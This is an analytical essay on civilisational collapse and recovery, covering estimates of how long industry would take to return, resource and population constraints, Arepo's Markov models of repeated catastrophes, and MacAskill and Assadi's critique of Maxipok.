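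Most of the speed comes from the row for institutions and values, which Rodriguez called a very speculative part of her analysis. Without it, the combined multiplier is about 0.5 to 9, and the range rises from 100 to 3,700 years to roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. It is also odd to assume that people would forget how to farm but keep their respect for property rights and the scientific method.

Rodriguez put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She compared the time industry would take to return with the natural rate of extinction, which is probably below one in 870,000 a year. Her estimate is therefore the chance that humanity would avoid natural extinction during the wait, assuming that industry would eventually return. It leaves out war and any lasting obstacle that would make recovery impossible, so even 97% is too high as an estimate of the chance of recovery.

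Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering back to industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows around 2,000 years for hunter-gatherers to establish farming, 2,500 for farmers to build a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 for that society to industrialise fully. The 2,500-year figure comes from 23 historical sequences in Seshat, a large database of past societies. These times assume favourable conditions and don't include the chance of getting stuck. Jehn thought a return to pre-industrial society fairly likely, because such societies arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas, but he was quite uncertain about the step to industry.

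One reader of Rodriguez's draft thought 200 years would be enough, because people who knew aeroplanes were possible would work hard to build them. All these estimates depend on the conditions in which recovery begins. Someone who expects the survivors to include engineers and have working tractors will expect a much faster recovery than someone who imagines the survivors' great-great-grandchildren living by hunting.

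A damaged climate could slow every stage. After writing her draft, Rodriguez came to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he says it is hard to see how even severe climate change could lead directly to collapse. Richer countries could adapt, temperate regions would suffer less, and some frozen land would become usable. This is a reasonable argument about whether climate change would cause a collapse, but it is less reassuring about recovery, since the survivors would no longer be rich.

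### Coal and ores

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of this easily reached coal. A Happier World says a population of 80 million would have "an incredibly hard time industrializing" without it. MacAskill (2022) called Dartnell's 2015 essay on the problem excellent and noted its unwelcome conclusion that rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult.

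A great deal of coal remains underground, but people could use only what they could reach without modern machinery. Some abandoned surface mines would leave seams exposed, while others would flood. Charcoal is a partial substitute. It burns hotter than coal, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with it, though with the help of lorries and electricity. A small population would also have plenty of wood. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, which is half a hectare for each person today but would be 50 hectares for each of 80 million survivors. This advantage would shrink as the population grew, and moving wood long distances without engines is slow.

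Wind and water could supply electricity early on. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. She estimates that an average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and an average American 90,000, so one windmill would meet the current energy needs of about one European or half an American. An early industrial society would need much less energy per person, but it would also need very high temperatures to make steel, brick and cement, which windmills are poorly suited to producing.

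Metals would be less of a problem, at least in a first rebuilding. Miners have taken the richest ores, but most of the metal is still on the surface in cars, bridges and pipes, and melting scrap takes less skill than smelting ore. If 1% of people survived and most structures were intact, each survivor would have 100 times as much metal available as a person has now. Some old objects would save even more work. Engineers needed two or three centuries to develop a precise metal screw thread, but anyone who found one good lead screw could use it to cut more. Phosphorus for fertiliser would be harder to recover, because much of it has washed into rivers and the sea.

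Expensive energy might prevent the survivors from rebuilding industry, not just slow them down. If output grew by 0.5% a year and population by 1%, people would become steadily poorer and have less to spare for building machines. A shortage of coal could make a collapse permanent in this way, unless someone found another source of cheap energy or families became smaller. Permanent failure for this reason seems unlikely because survivors could use charcoal, water power and scrap, but nobody has shown that these would be enough, and each further collapse would leave fewer resources for rebuilding.

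### Books and skills

Modern survivors would have far better records than people had after the fall of Rome. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. Around 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries.

Surviving objects alone do not always let people recover a lost technology. Rome's Pantheon survived, yet builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the art of building seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Rodriguez thinks books would prevent most such losses, which is very plausible for germ theory or crop rotation. But Pinsent points out in *Population After a Catastrophe* that having information about a hydroelectric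 plant does not give anyone the expertise to run it.

Some skills might be lost with the people who had them. If 99% of people died at random, a trade with 100,000 practitioners would keep about 1,000 of them, but a speciality with only 100 would have a 37% chance of losing them all. Teams would be even more fragile, because two particular colleagues would have only a one in 10,000 chance of both surviving. The world would still have people who understood turbines, semiconductors and vaccines, but very few of them would have worked together before or be living near the right equipment.

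Small groups also tend to lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares learning to photocopying because most pupils end up a little less skilled than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils surpass the teacher and everyone else can copy them, but a small population may have no such pupils. If the survivors' grandchildren had no use for chemistry, they might stop teaching it, and later generations would not understand the books.

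In the 1980s, a man built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. This shows that the technical steps are possible. But all of these people could buy food and get help if they hurt themselves, so their success doesn't show that a hungry village would spend years on the work.

### Was industrialisation likely?

Survivors who rebuilt quickly would mainly be copying existing technology, but if knowledge faded first, their descendants would need something like a new industrial revolution. The disagreement between the historians Beckstead consulted would then matter a great deal. Christian thought the general features of industrialisation were essentially inevitable, while Mokyr thought industrialisation depended on Europe's unusual scientific culture.

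Industry began only once, in Britain, but this is weak evidence for Mokyr's view. Farming began several times because distant regions had little contact. By the eighteenth century, ships carried goods and ideas around the world, so the first industrial revolution spread before a second could begin elsewhere.

Two earlier societies also appear to have come close to industrializing. The Roman economy had growing trade, coal production and demand for consumer goods. Song China, between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery. Those who agree with Christian can argue that one of these societies would eventually have industrialized. Those who agree with Mokyr can reply that both stopped short, perhaps because they lacked whatever Britain had. Jehn adds that some inventions came late because nobody had thought of them, not because the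 technology was missing. Jehn's example is the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did.

Survivors who had heard of steam engines would have an enormous advantage over the people who had to invent them. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using methods that other countries had already developed. But those countries also sold China machines and trained its engineers, whereas survivors of a worldwide collapse would have only books and ruins. Industrializing would therefore be easier for them than it was for Britain, which did it first, but harder than it was for China.

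To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose survivors have a 60% chance of restoring industry within two generations, and that if they fail, their descendants have an 80% chance of doing it later. *C* is then 20% of 40%, or 8%. If Mokyr's view lowers the later chance to 30%, *C* rises to 28%. But if the survivors have a 95% chance of a quick restart, the same change raises *C* only from 1% to 3.5%. The historians' disagreement is almost irrelevant if a quick restart is likely, which is a strong reason to preserve seeds, tools and manuals for the first generation.

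### Would the population grow back?

At 1% growth a year, 80 million people would become 8 billion in about 460 years (ln(100)/ln(1.01) ≈ 463). At 2% it would take about 230 years, and at 0.1%, close to the world's growth rate between 1000 and 1500, about 4,600. A hundredfold increase takes the same time whatever the starting size, so 800,000 people growing at 1% would also need about 460 years to reach 80 million.

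Pinsent doubts that the population would ever return to its old level. World population grew from 1 billion to 8 billion because death rates fell long before birth rates did. Pinsent expects that gap to be much smaller after a catastrophe that left 1 billion people. A woman who had planned to have one or two children would not want five, so birth rates would start lower than they did in 1800. If the survivors rebuilt quickly, birth rates would also fall back to present levels in far less than 200 years, and the population would reach a lower peak. If they rebuilt slowly, the population might grow for longer, but there would be more time for something to go wrong.

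Below-replacement fertility would then be more urgent. Nearly every rich country has fewer births than it needs to keep its population steady, and a smaller world would have less time and fewer researchers to find a remedy. With 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 73% as large as the last, and 80 million people become 3.5 million in ten generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that, in standard population models, events other than extinction can also permanently affect population size. For example, if birth and death rates don't depend on population size, a world that loses half its people will always be half as large as it would otherwise have been.

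The usual reply is that selection favours larger families. Suppose 1% of the 80 million survivors belong to communities that raise four children per woman, and everyone else raises 1.6. If all the children stay in the community they were born in, the first group doubles every generation while the other shrinks by a fifth. The two groups are about the same size after five generations, and by the seventh the total population is larger than at the start.

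Pinsent answers that children often leave such communities, and that the communities become less distinctive as they grow. In a 2011 survey, American Mormons reported an average of 2.6 children, against 1.8 for the general population. The difference was much larger in the days of Brigham Young, who had more than 50 children. If half the children in the example left and adopted ordinary habits, the large-family group would never grow, and the total population would settle at about 5 million. The group grows only if women in it have, on average, more than two children who stay.

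When readers pressed the point, Pinsent accepted that some group might eventually keep its children as members and maintain its birth rate, and that this was more likely after a catastrophe. Over many generations selection seems the stronger force, because one such group would be enough. There is also a rough limit to how far the population would fall, because if numbers dropped so low that industry stopped, people would probably return to the large families of every known pre-industrial society. Pinsent's argument is therefore better evidence for a smaller, slower or less free civilisation than for permanent collapse.

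Industry could also run with far fewer than 8 billion people. The world had about 1 billion when Britain industrialised, and 80 million people growing at 1% a year would reach that number in about 250 years. A simple industrial economy could be smaller still. Zach Weinersmith, who has written about settling space, told 80,000 Hours that a Mars colony would probably need about a million people, and possibly many times more, to survive without supplies from Earth. The lowest estimate he had found was 100,000, which assumed great advances in robotics. Survivors on Earth would already have air, soil and scrap, so they could manage with fewer people or simpler machines. But a few tens of thousands could hardly keep a modern economy going, and they would have to preserve the knowledge behind it for centuries while their numbers grew.

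### A survey on the loss of industry

Denkenberger and colleagues are among the few researchers who have asked people how much a complete loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential. For *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, they polled an audience after a presentation at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. Respondents estimated the reduction both with current preparations and after spending about $30 million on better ones. The researchers put the answers directly into a model comparing this spending with work on AI safety.

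The audience included many people who knew about existential risk, but it was not a random sample of experts on agriculture, engineering or economic history. The respondents had also just heard a talk on the subject, which may have influenced them. Most importantly, the poll asked for the total reduction in potential. A respondent who feared extinction, one who feared permanent collapse and one who expected recovery under a dictatorship could all have given the same figure, so we can't infer *C* from the answers. They are best treated as a record of how worried one well-informed audience was. A reader of Rodriguez's draft, who mentioned costly minerals, an unstable climate and worse values after recovery, guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's potential by about 10%.

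### What would settle the matter

Much of the evidence on whether industrial society would fail would be fairly easy to collect. Governments could find out which regions can run their own power, water and food systems without imports, and for how long. They could also ask the operators of each essential plant how many staff it can lose before it has to stop. If many regions could last a year alone, a worldwide collapse at a 40% or 50% loss would look very unlikely. Computer models are less helpful, because a model with dozens of adjustable parameters can match the past and still be wrong about an unprecedented shock.

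Recovery can be tested too, though less easily. Engineers could try to make steel, sulphuric acid and a working generator using only charcoal, water power, scrap and library books, and record how much labour and land they needed. Teams without the relevant training should try too, since their failures would show which skills the books leave out. Archaeologists could count how many societies that lost a technology later regained it, and how many never did. If a few hundred people could produce useful machinery within several years while growing their own food, that would greatly weaken the case for permanent collapse. If they could not do it even with expert help, MacAskill's 80 million survivors would have a harder time recovering than he thinks.

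## Would a rebuilt civilisation have worse odds?

If survivors restore industry, whether in two generations or in five thousand years, their descendants could again make nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and might destroy everything that had been rebuilt. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this stage the *time of perils*, when a civilisation can destroy itself but has no refuge from the destruction. Our own began in about 1945. The long-term future depends on whether some civilisation eventually gets through this stage, and restoring industry is only a step towards that.

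Much of the work on this question comes from a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as Arepo. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) began a series of posts on the expected loss from catastrophes short of extinction. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) split the chance of long-term success after a catastrophe into the chance of recovery and the chance of success once a civilisation has recovered. Researchers have written a good deal about recovery but almost nothing about what follows it. MacAskill put the chance of recovery from one severe catastrophe at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% without easily accessible fossil fuels, but did not estimate the rebuilt civilisation's prospects.

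Our own civilisation proves that industry is possible, but not that a civilisation can get through a time of perils, because none has yet done so. Arepo suspects that people take our civilisation as proof that this hard part can be done too.

Arepo defines success as settling other stars for much of the time that the universe stays habitable. The argument also applies if success means only a billion safe years on Earth, since a rebuilt civilisation would still have to stop endangering itself.

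### Three models

The series includes three models, all *Markov chains*. A Markov chain is a list of states with a probability of moving from each one to each of the others, where the next move depends only on the present state.

In the *cyclical model*, a civilisation at a given level of technology has the same prospects however many times its predecessors have collapsed. The original version had a separate state for survival just after a catastrophe. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) dropped this state because Rodriguez's work suggested that people would almost certainly survive. The revised version also separates our time of perils from all later ones.

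| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Preindustrial | Technology from before the industrial revolution | Industrial, extinction |
| Industrial | Early industry, without the means to cause its own collapse | Future perils, extinction |
| Current perils | The world since 1945 | Multiplanetary, any of the setbacks, extinction |
| Future perils | Similar dangers, after a serious setback | Multiplanetary, interstellar, industrial, preindustrial, extinction |
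| Multiplanetary | At least two isolated settlements, each able to found others alone | Interstellar, a setback, extinction |
| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars | None, because the model treats it as safe |
| Extinction | No descendants left to escape the Sun's death | None |

Permanent stagnation and permanent dictatorship have no states of their own. They count as ways of never reaching the stars.

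Arepo had several reasons for treating later times of perils differently. People in them would have almost no fossil fuels, and would have to survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to where we are now. But they would have at least one disaster and one earlier civilisation's technology to learn from.

In the *decay model*, the probabilities depend on how many collapses have happened so far. They might change a little with each collapse, or suddenly, for instance if the first rebuilt civilisation burned the last useful coal. The *perils-focused model* also divides the time of perils into years of technological progress, and the multiplanetary state by number of settlements. Danger can then rise or fall as technology advances, and a recession can set a civilisation back a few years of progress without destroying it.

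Even small setbacks reduce long-term expected value in this last model. In one example, the annual risk of collapse during the time of perils is 0.2%, and a depression sets the world back ten years. Ten more years of exposure add about 2% to the risk of collapse. If a collapse would cut the chance of long-term success by 20%, the depression lowers long-term expected value by 20% of 2%, or about 0.4%. That loss is tiny compared with extinction, but severe depressions are much more common.

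A later post in the series, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, includes calculators based on the models. It gives one early estimate, "not to be taken too seriously", in which our present chance of reaching the stars is 52%. The chance falls to 28% for a civilisation in a later time of perils, 27% for an industrial one and 23% for a preindustrial one. A fall to preindustrial technology would therefore equal 0.56 units of extinction, and a fall to a later time of perils 0.47. Most of the loss in this estimate comes from facing the perils again with worse odds, and very little from the difficulty of regaining industry.

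### What one collapse costs

A simpler calculation, not one of Arepo's models, shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a civilisation in its time of perils reaches safety with chance *s*, collapses with chance *c*, and otherwise goes extinct. After a collapse, industry returns with chance ρ. Each new attempt multiplies the chance of reaching safety by δ, so that chance stays the same if δ is 1 and halves each time if δ is 0.5. The chance of collapse stays at *c*, so the chance of extinction rises by as much as the chance of safety falls.

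Let *V* be the chance of ever reaching safety. A civilisation can succeed now, or it can collapse, recover and face the same prospects again with every chance of success multiplied by δ:

*V* = *s* + *cρδV*, so *V* = *s*/(1 − *cρδ*)

Just after a collapse, the chance of ever reaching safety is *ρδV*. Extinction would cost all of *V*, so one collapse costs (*V* − *ρδV*)/*V*, or

1 − *ρδ* units of extinction

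If ρ is 0.9, the loss from a collapse is 0.10 units when δ is 1 and 0.55 when δ is 0.5. With the same ρ and invented values of 50% for *s* and 40% for *c*, a collapse lowers the chance of eventual safety from 78% to 70% when δ is 1, and from 61% to 27% when δ is 0.5.

The final expression does not contain *s* or *c*, so an optimist and a pessimist about the present century can agree on the relative loss from a collapse if they agree about recovery and how the odds change. The expression is equivalent to the earlier formula for expected loss, with ρ = 1 − *E* − *C* and δ = 1 − *w*. It includes only changes in the odds, so a successful future counts as equally good whoever builds it.

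If δ were low, the jump in losses would come at collapse rather than at extinction. With a δ of 0.1, a collapse would cause a loss of 0.9 units even if recovery were certain. Nearly all of the loss from extinction would then occur when industry failed, perhaps while billions of people were still alive.

Two of the simplifications matter. A constant δ means that every collapse does the same proportional damage, but some losses happen only once. If the first collapse halved *s* and later ones left it unchanged, the loss in the example would be 0.45 instead of 0.55. The calculation also measures the loss from the start of an attempt, and a civilisation most of the way through one has more to lose.

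Advanced AI illustrates this. Suppose that building it carries a 10% risk of extinction, that nothing else threatens the long-term future, and that people always recover from a collapse. A collapse before they build it doesn't change the expected value of the long-term future, because they face the same 10% risk either way. But if they build it safely, then lose the technology in a collapse and have to run the risk again, that value falls by 10%.

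### What could lower the odds

Used-up resources are the most obvious reason to expect worse odds next time. Scrap metal would help the first rebuilders, as Rodriguez and others have argued, but not for ever. Arepo cites a popular book that describes a suburb 500 years after its people have gone, when little metal remains except aluminium parts and stainless steel pans. Recycling also loses metal. If each round lost 5% and people recycled their metal every ten years, about half would be gone after 130 years.

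A longer gap between civilisations would restore some resources and destroy others. After 50 years, the steel would remain but the climate would still be damaged. After 10,000 years, forests would have regrown and much of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air, but most exposed steel would have rusted away. The type of catastrophe also matters, since a pandemic leaves bridges and vehicles intact and a nuclear war may not.

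Leftover weapons are another danger. A reader of the essay suggested that the next society might be able to launch our nuclear missiles long before it could build its own. Warheads need regular maintenance, so most would probably fail within decades. But their plutonium would last for thousands of years, so later builders could skip one of the hardest steps in making a bomb.

A second disaster could also strike while people were still weak. Suppose governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a pandemic stopped the flights. The particles would fall out within a few years, and the warming they had suppressed would follow quickly, just as farmers were trying to feed the survivors without fuel or fertiliser. In this example the first catastrophe causes the second, but Beckstead's risky stall would be dangerous even without such a link, because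 a long delay gives unrelated disasters more time to occur.

Little has been published on successive catastrophes. The clearest mention of failure after recovery that Arepo could recall was in *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, which notes the possibility but doesn't discuss how likely it is. The Markov models handle disasters in quick succession badly. For example, if survivors with preindustrial farms fired an old missile, the models would have to count the launch as part of the original catastrophe.

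### What could raise them

Survivors might be more careful than we are because, unlike us, they would know of a civilisation that had destroyed itself. They might restrict dangerous research from the start. But Beckstead thought people learn narrow lessons from disasters, and any lesson would also have to last until civilisation recovered. If caution faded after three generations, it would not help people who regained nuclear weapons after thirty generations.

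Scarcity might improve the odds too. The reader who worried about leftover missiles also suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources would have to live more sustainably, and might become less reckless in other ways. This is possible, but many societies have responded to scarcity by fighting over what was left.

Surviving knowledge would speed up recovery, and a faster passage through the time of perils means fewer years in which to collapse. But libraries that preserve chemistry also preserve knowledge of how to make explosives. Surviving knowledge improves a rebuilt civilisation's odds only if it helps with protection more than with weapons, and some protective knowledge may be especially easy to lose. For example, methods for making advanced AI safe exist mostly in digital files and in the heads of a few specialists, and unpowered solid-state drives can begin to lose data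 within years.

Apart from any damage it did, a collapse would also be evidence that our odds had been poor all along. Suppose we think it equally likely that times of perils are easy, with a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of collapse, or hard, with a 10% chance of success and an 80% chance of collapse. Our present chance of success is 50%. If we then collapse, times of perils are probably hard, and the next attempt has only about a 15% chance of success even if it starts with every resource intact. The collapse would not have caused most of that fall, because preventing it would not have made a hard world easy. An estimate of δ used to decide what prevention is worth should therefore exclude this part.

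### The apple tree

In a 2025 essay, Arepo argues that a rebuilt civilisation would have worse odds mainly because of resource decline. Arepo imagines a civilisation that gets all its food from an immensely tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose their ladders, the next civilisation has to start again with short ones, when the lower branches are already bare.

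If the annual risk of collapse is *r* and safety is *N* years away, the chance of getting there without a collapse is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Each collapse slows progress by a factor *f*, which Arepo calls *friction*, so the civilisation after one collapse needs *fN* years, the next needs *f*²*N*, and so on. Slower progress leaves people with dangerous weapons for longer and uses up still more resources.

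Arepo tries totals of 120, 155 and 360 years, counted from 1945, of which we have already survived 80, and annual risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.6%. In the most favourable case, our chance of success is 96%, but if friction is 16, the next civilisation's chance is only 15%, which makes a single collapse about 0.84 times as bad as extinction. A friction of 16 might describe a world in which most energy had to come from solar power with no gains in efficiency. Arepo thinks the true friction could be even higher, but is extremely hard to estimate, even to within orders of magnitude.

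The figure of 0.84 compares one attempt with the next and ignores any later ones. This omission matters a great deal when friction is low, but hardly at all when it is high, because later attempts then have almost no chance. The table uses Arepo's middle values, 155 years and 0.3%, which give us an 80% chance now. Its last column is a new calculation that adds every later attempt and assumes industry always returns.

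| Friction | Next civilisation's chance | Cost, counting the next attempt only | Cost, counting all later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 16 | Under 0.1% | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

If each recovery had a 10% chance of failing, the 0.13 would rise to about 0.25. So a collapse is nearly as bad as extinction if friction is 4 or more, and a much smaller loss if it is 1.4, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

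The right strategy also depends on friction. If friction is high, humanity has only a few attempts, and leaving resources for later civilisations may help more than speeding up any one recovery. If friction is low but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, humanity might need hundreds of attempts. A mild, lasting harm such as toxic metals in the soil would slightly lower the odds of each one, which could add up to a large loss.

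### Does it depend on the numbers?

Michael Dickens replied to the essay that its conclusion about priorities "depends on the numbers". The model can express how bad a collapse is relative to extinction, but its structure doesn't make the answer large, and he suspected it was small. He also thought the apple tree parable illustrated the wrong point. Bare lower branches make it hard to rebuild the ladders, which is a problem for recovery, but a civilisation that has rebuilt them can reach as high as the last one did. Arepo accepted this criticism of the parable and said a later version might fix it.

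Dickens asked for explicit modelling of when these catastrophes would matter more than the risk of extinction from AI. Arepo agreed that it was needed and listed what it would require, including the yearly risk of AI and other catastrophes of various sizes, the difficulty of recovering from each, and the difficulty of succeeding afterwards. The list also asks whether a well-behaved AI would remove the other dangers, and whether AI safety is a problem that people solve once or again with every new system. (The essay concedes that its argument is irrelevant if AI will soon either kill everyone or solve all our other problems.)

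As a rough answer, Arepo supposed that the annual risk of a non-extinction catastrophe was 1% to 2%, or 20% to 35% over ten to twenty years. If a collapse lowered the chance of success by at least 10%, the threat would lie between cautious and pessimistic estimates of the risk from AI. The 20% to 35% range fits only twenty years, since the risk over ten would be about 10% to 18%. More importantly, 1% to 2% is at the top of the essay's range for the annual risk. At 0.1% a year, the risk over twenty years is 2%, and a 10% reduction in the chance of success would then mean an expected loss of 0.2% of the future.

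The high figure rests mainly on nuclear near misses. Arepo combined President Kennedy's lowest estimate of the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis, one in three, with guesses about two other incidents. In one, during the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch. In the other, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report an apparent American attack. Together, these estimates gave a 35% chance of having avoided nuclear war since 1945, or a risk of 1.3% a year. Arepo raised this to 1.6% to allow for other dangers.

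Kennedy did not know about the submarine, but his estimate may have allowed for accidents of that kind. Leaving the submarine out lowers the estimated risk to about 0.9% a year. A nuclear war also might not cause a worldwide collapse, so even a correct figure for war would be too high for *r*. The low and middle values seem the better guide. They draw on published forecasts that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley collected.

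A deeper problem is that the formula applies the same risk to every year, however slow progress is. If danger comes mainly from new inventions, and scarcity slows weapons research as much as everything else, a friction of 4 would quadruple the time and cut the annual risk to a quarter. Starting from 155 years and an annual risk of 0.3%, the next civilisation's chance would then be about 63%, the same as with no friction, instead of 16%. The record since 1945 gives some support to Arepo's assumption. Petrov's false alarm came more than twenty years after both sides had nuclear missiles, so keeping old weapons is dangerous as well as inventing new ones. Engineered diseases may be different, because the danger could grow with each advance in biology. Danger probably comes from both old weapons and new inventions, which would make friction less harmful than the essay's tables imply.

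### Estimates still missing

Even a rough estimate of δ would be useful. With ρ at 0.9, the loss from a collapse is more than half a unit if δ is below about 0.56, and more than 0.9 of a unit if δ is below about 0.11. Greaves suggested losses of these two sizes as cut-offs for an existential catastrophe, so the estimate mainly needs to show whether a collapse would roughly halve the odds of success, nearly destroy them or leave them much as they were.

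Forecasters could estimate the chance that a civilisation with 1945 technology gets through its time of perils without another collapse, first with the resources people had in 1945 and then with those a collapse today would leave. The ratio of the two probabilities would be a direct estimate of δ. Engineers could test the resource part by working out how much energy and labour it would take to get from 1945 technology to today's without coal or oil. Researchers could study the towns around Chernobyl, abandoned in 1986, to see how quickly unmaintained buildings and machines become useless as scrap.

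Historians could help estimate *r* by counting the near misses in each decade and recording whether they involved new or old weapons. If most involved weapons that had been in service for years, a slower civilisation would be in more danger, and most of the weight Arepo gives to friction would be justified.

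## Does the value of the future also have a threshold?

A civilisation that rebuilt its industry and got through its time of perils could still waste most of its future. It might last a billion years under a cruel government, or spend its resources on things of little value. In the formula for expected loss, this waste belongs in *w*, the share of future value lost even if civilisation recovers.

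Some people think that *w* also has a threshold. They think a surviving civilisation below some level of quality ends up with almost no value, one above it ends up close to the best possible future, and very few end up in between. A catastrophe that left slightly worse institutions would then do no lasting harm unless it pushed the survivors below that level. If they are wrong, a catastrophe, or a policy meant to prevent one, could reduce the future's value by 5% or 30%.

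*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, measures the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 30% of the best one if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of near-term extinction.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

In 2002, Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. Some risk of extinction always remains, so people following maximin would plan as if extinction were certain and might as well just enjoy the present. Bostrom called Maxipok a kind of *satisficing* rule, meaning a rule for getting a good enough result. Under Maxipok, turning an okay future into a superb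 one doesn't count as an improvement.

That omission matters little if okay futures are nearly all alike. Bostrom discussed this condition in an e-mail that Beckstead (2013) published in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought that extinction was "quite dichotomous", and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", or get ever closer to it. But he granted that the world's values and its ability to cooperate might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the future might vary with them. Beckstead thought that, unless we are highly confident of this convergence, the vast size of the future is not by itself a reason to prioritise existential risk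 over other lasting changes.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) state the assumption precisely, as *Dichotomy*, in order to argue against it. Dichotomy concerns how much difference intelligent life originating with humans will make to the value of the universe. It holds that the possible answers form two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, with very little probability between them, and that nothing we do can move the outcome outside the clusters. Maxipok follows if we can also meaningfully change the chance of landing in the low cluster, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi accept both further assumptions for the sake of argument.

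### Two kinds of impact

To compare Maxipok with its rivals, they split the effect of an action in two. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe if we waste the time or money we control, and *P*₁ the chance if we take the action. Let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be the expected value of the future in each case, provided that no such catastrophe happens. The action then changes expected value by

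(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

They call the first term *existential impact*, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a future in which civilisation survives without this government is worth 1, then *P*₀ is 0.99, *P*₁ is 1, *K*₀ is 1 and *K*₁ is 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it, but anyone who follows Maxipok must choose the government.

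The result depends on the danger passing within a century. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in every later century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94%. A government that permanently removed the risk would then be the better choice, despite the 5% loss it causes. The example also assumes that a 5% loss can happen, which a believer in Dichotomy would deny. So it shows how Maxipok could do harm if partial losses are possible, but gives no reason to think that they are.

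The formula has its own limitation, which is that it treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad. If we could turn a permanent regime of torture into one of mere stagnation, the formula would count this as no improvement, because both are existential catastrophes. Bostrom acknowledged something similar in his e-mail, where he described reducing outcomes with negative value as obviously important but outside the simple concept of existential risk.

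MacAskill thinks there is much more room to improve surviving futures than to improve the chance of survival. He puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century at roughly 80% or higher, and expects the future after that to be worth less than roughly 10% of the best feasible one. At exactly 80% and 10%, making survival certain would add 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%). Making every surviving future the best one would add 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. He is less sure that anyone knows how to achieve this, so he concludes only that the two goals have roughly similar priority.

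An average of 10% could arise with or without a threshold. Every surviving future might be worth about a tenth of the best, or one in ten might be superb and the rest nearly worthless. In the second case, almost all of the 72% would come from preventing near-total losses of value, which is the aim of Maxipok.

### Would good societies converge?

Suppose that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this with gravity, where a passing object either escapes a planet or gets pulled in. Civilisations might similarly move towards the best future if people gradually worked out what was right and acted on it.

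Their main objection is that an immortal dictator could hold power over the whole world. That world's future would depend mostly on the dictator's preferences, which could be anything from benevolent to cruel. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if moral knowledge always changed people's motives, a dictator who wanted to keep their present aims could refuse to listen to moral arguments. Without a dictator, people might still misjudge what is good, put their own interests first or be constrained by earlier decisions.

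Defenders of convergence can appeal to wealth. Suppose a person's utility is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on moral goods. Each extra pound they spend on themselves adds less utility than the one before, while each extra pound they spend on moral goods adds the same amount. As an invented example, let *f*(*x*) be 100 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) be 0.001*y*. The person spends the first £100,000 on themselves, because until then an extra pound adds more utility as luxury than as charity. Everything beyond that goes to moral goods, which is 90% of a fortune of £1 million and 99.99% of £1 billion. If future people are extremely rich, they could end up spending nearly all their resources on moral goods even if their wish to do good is weak.

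But the same mathematics applies to any desire that does not level off. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. One person's wish to be the richest person alive can be satisfied, but if many people have that wish, they can compete without limit. People with moral aims might also devote whole solar systems to temples for a god who does not exist.

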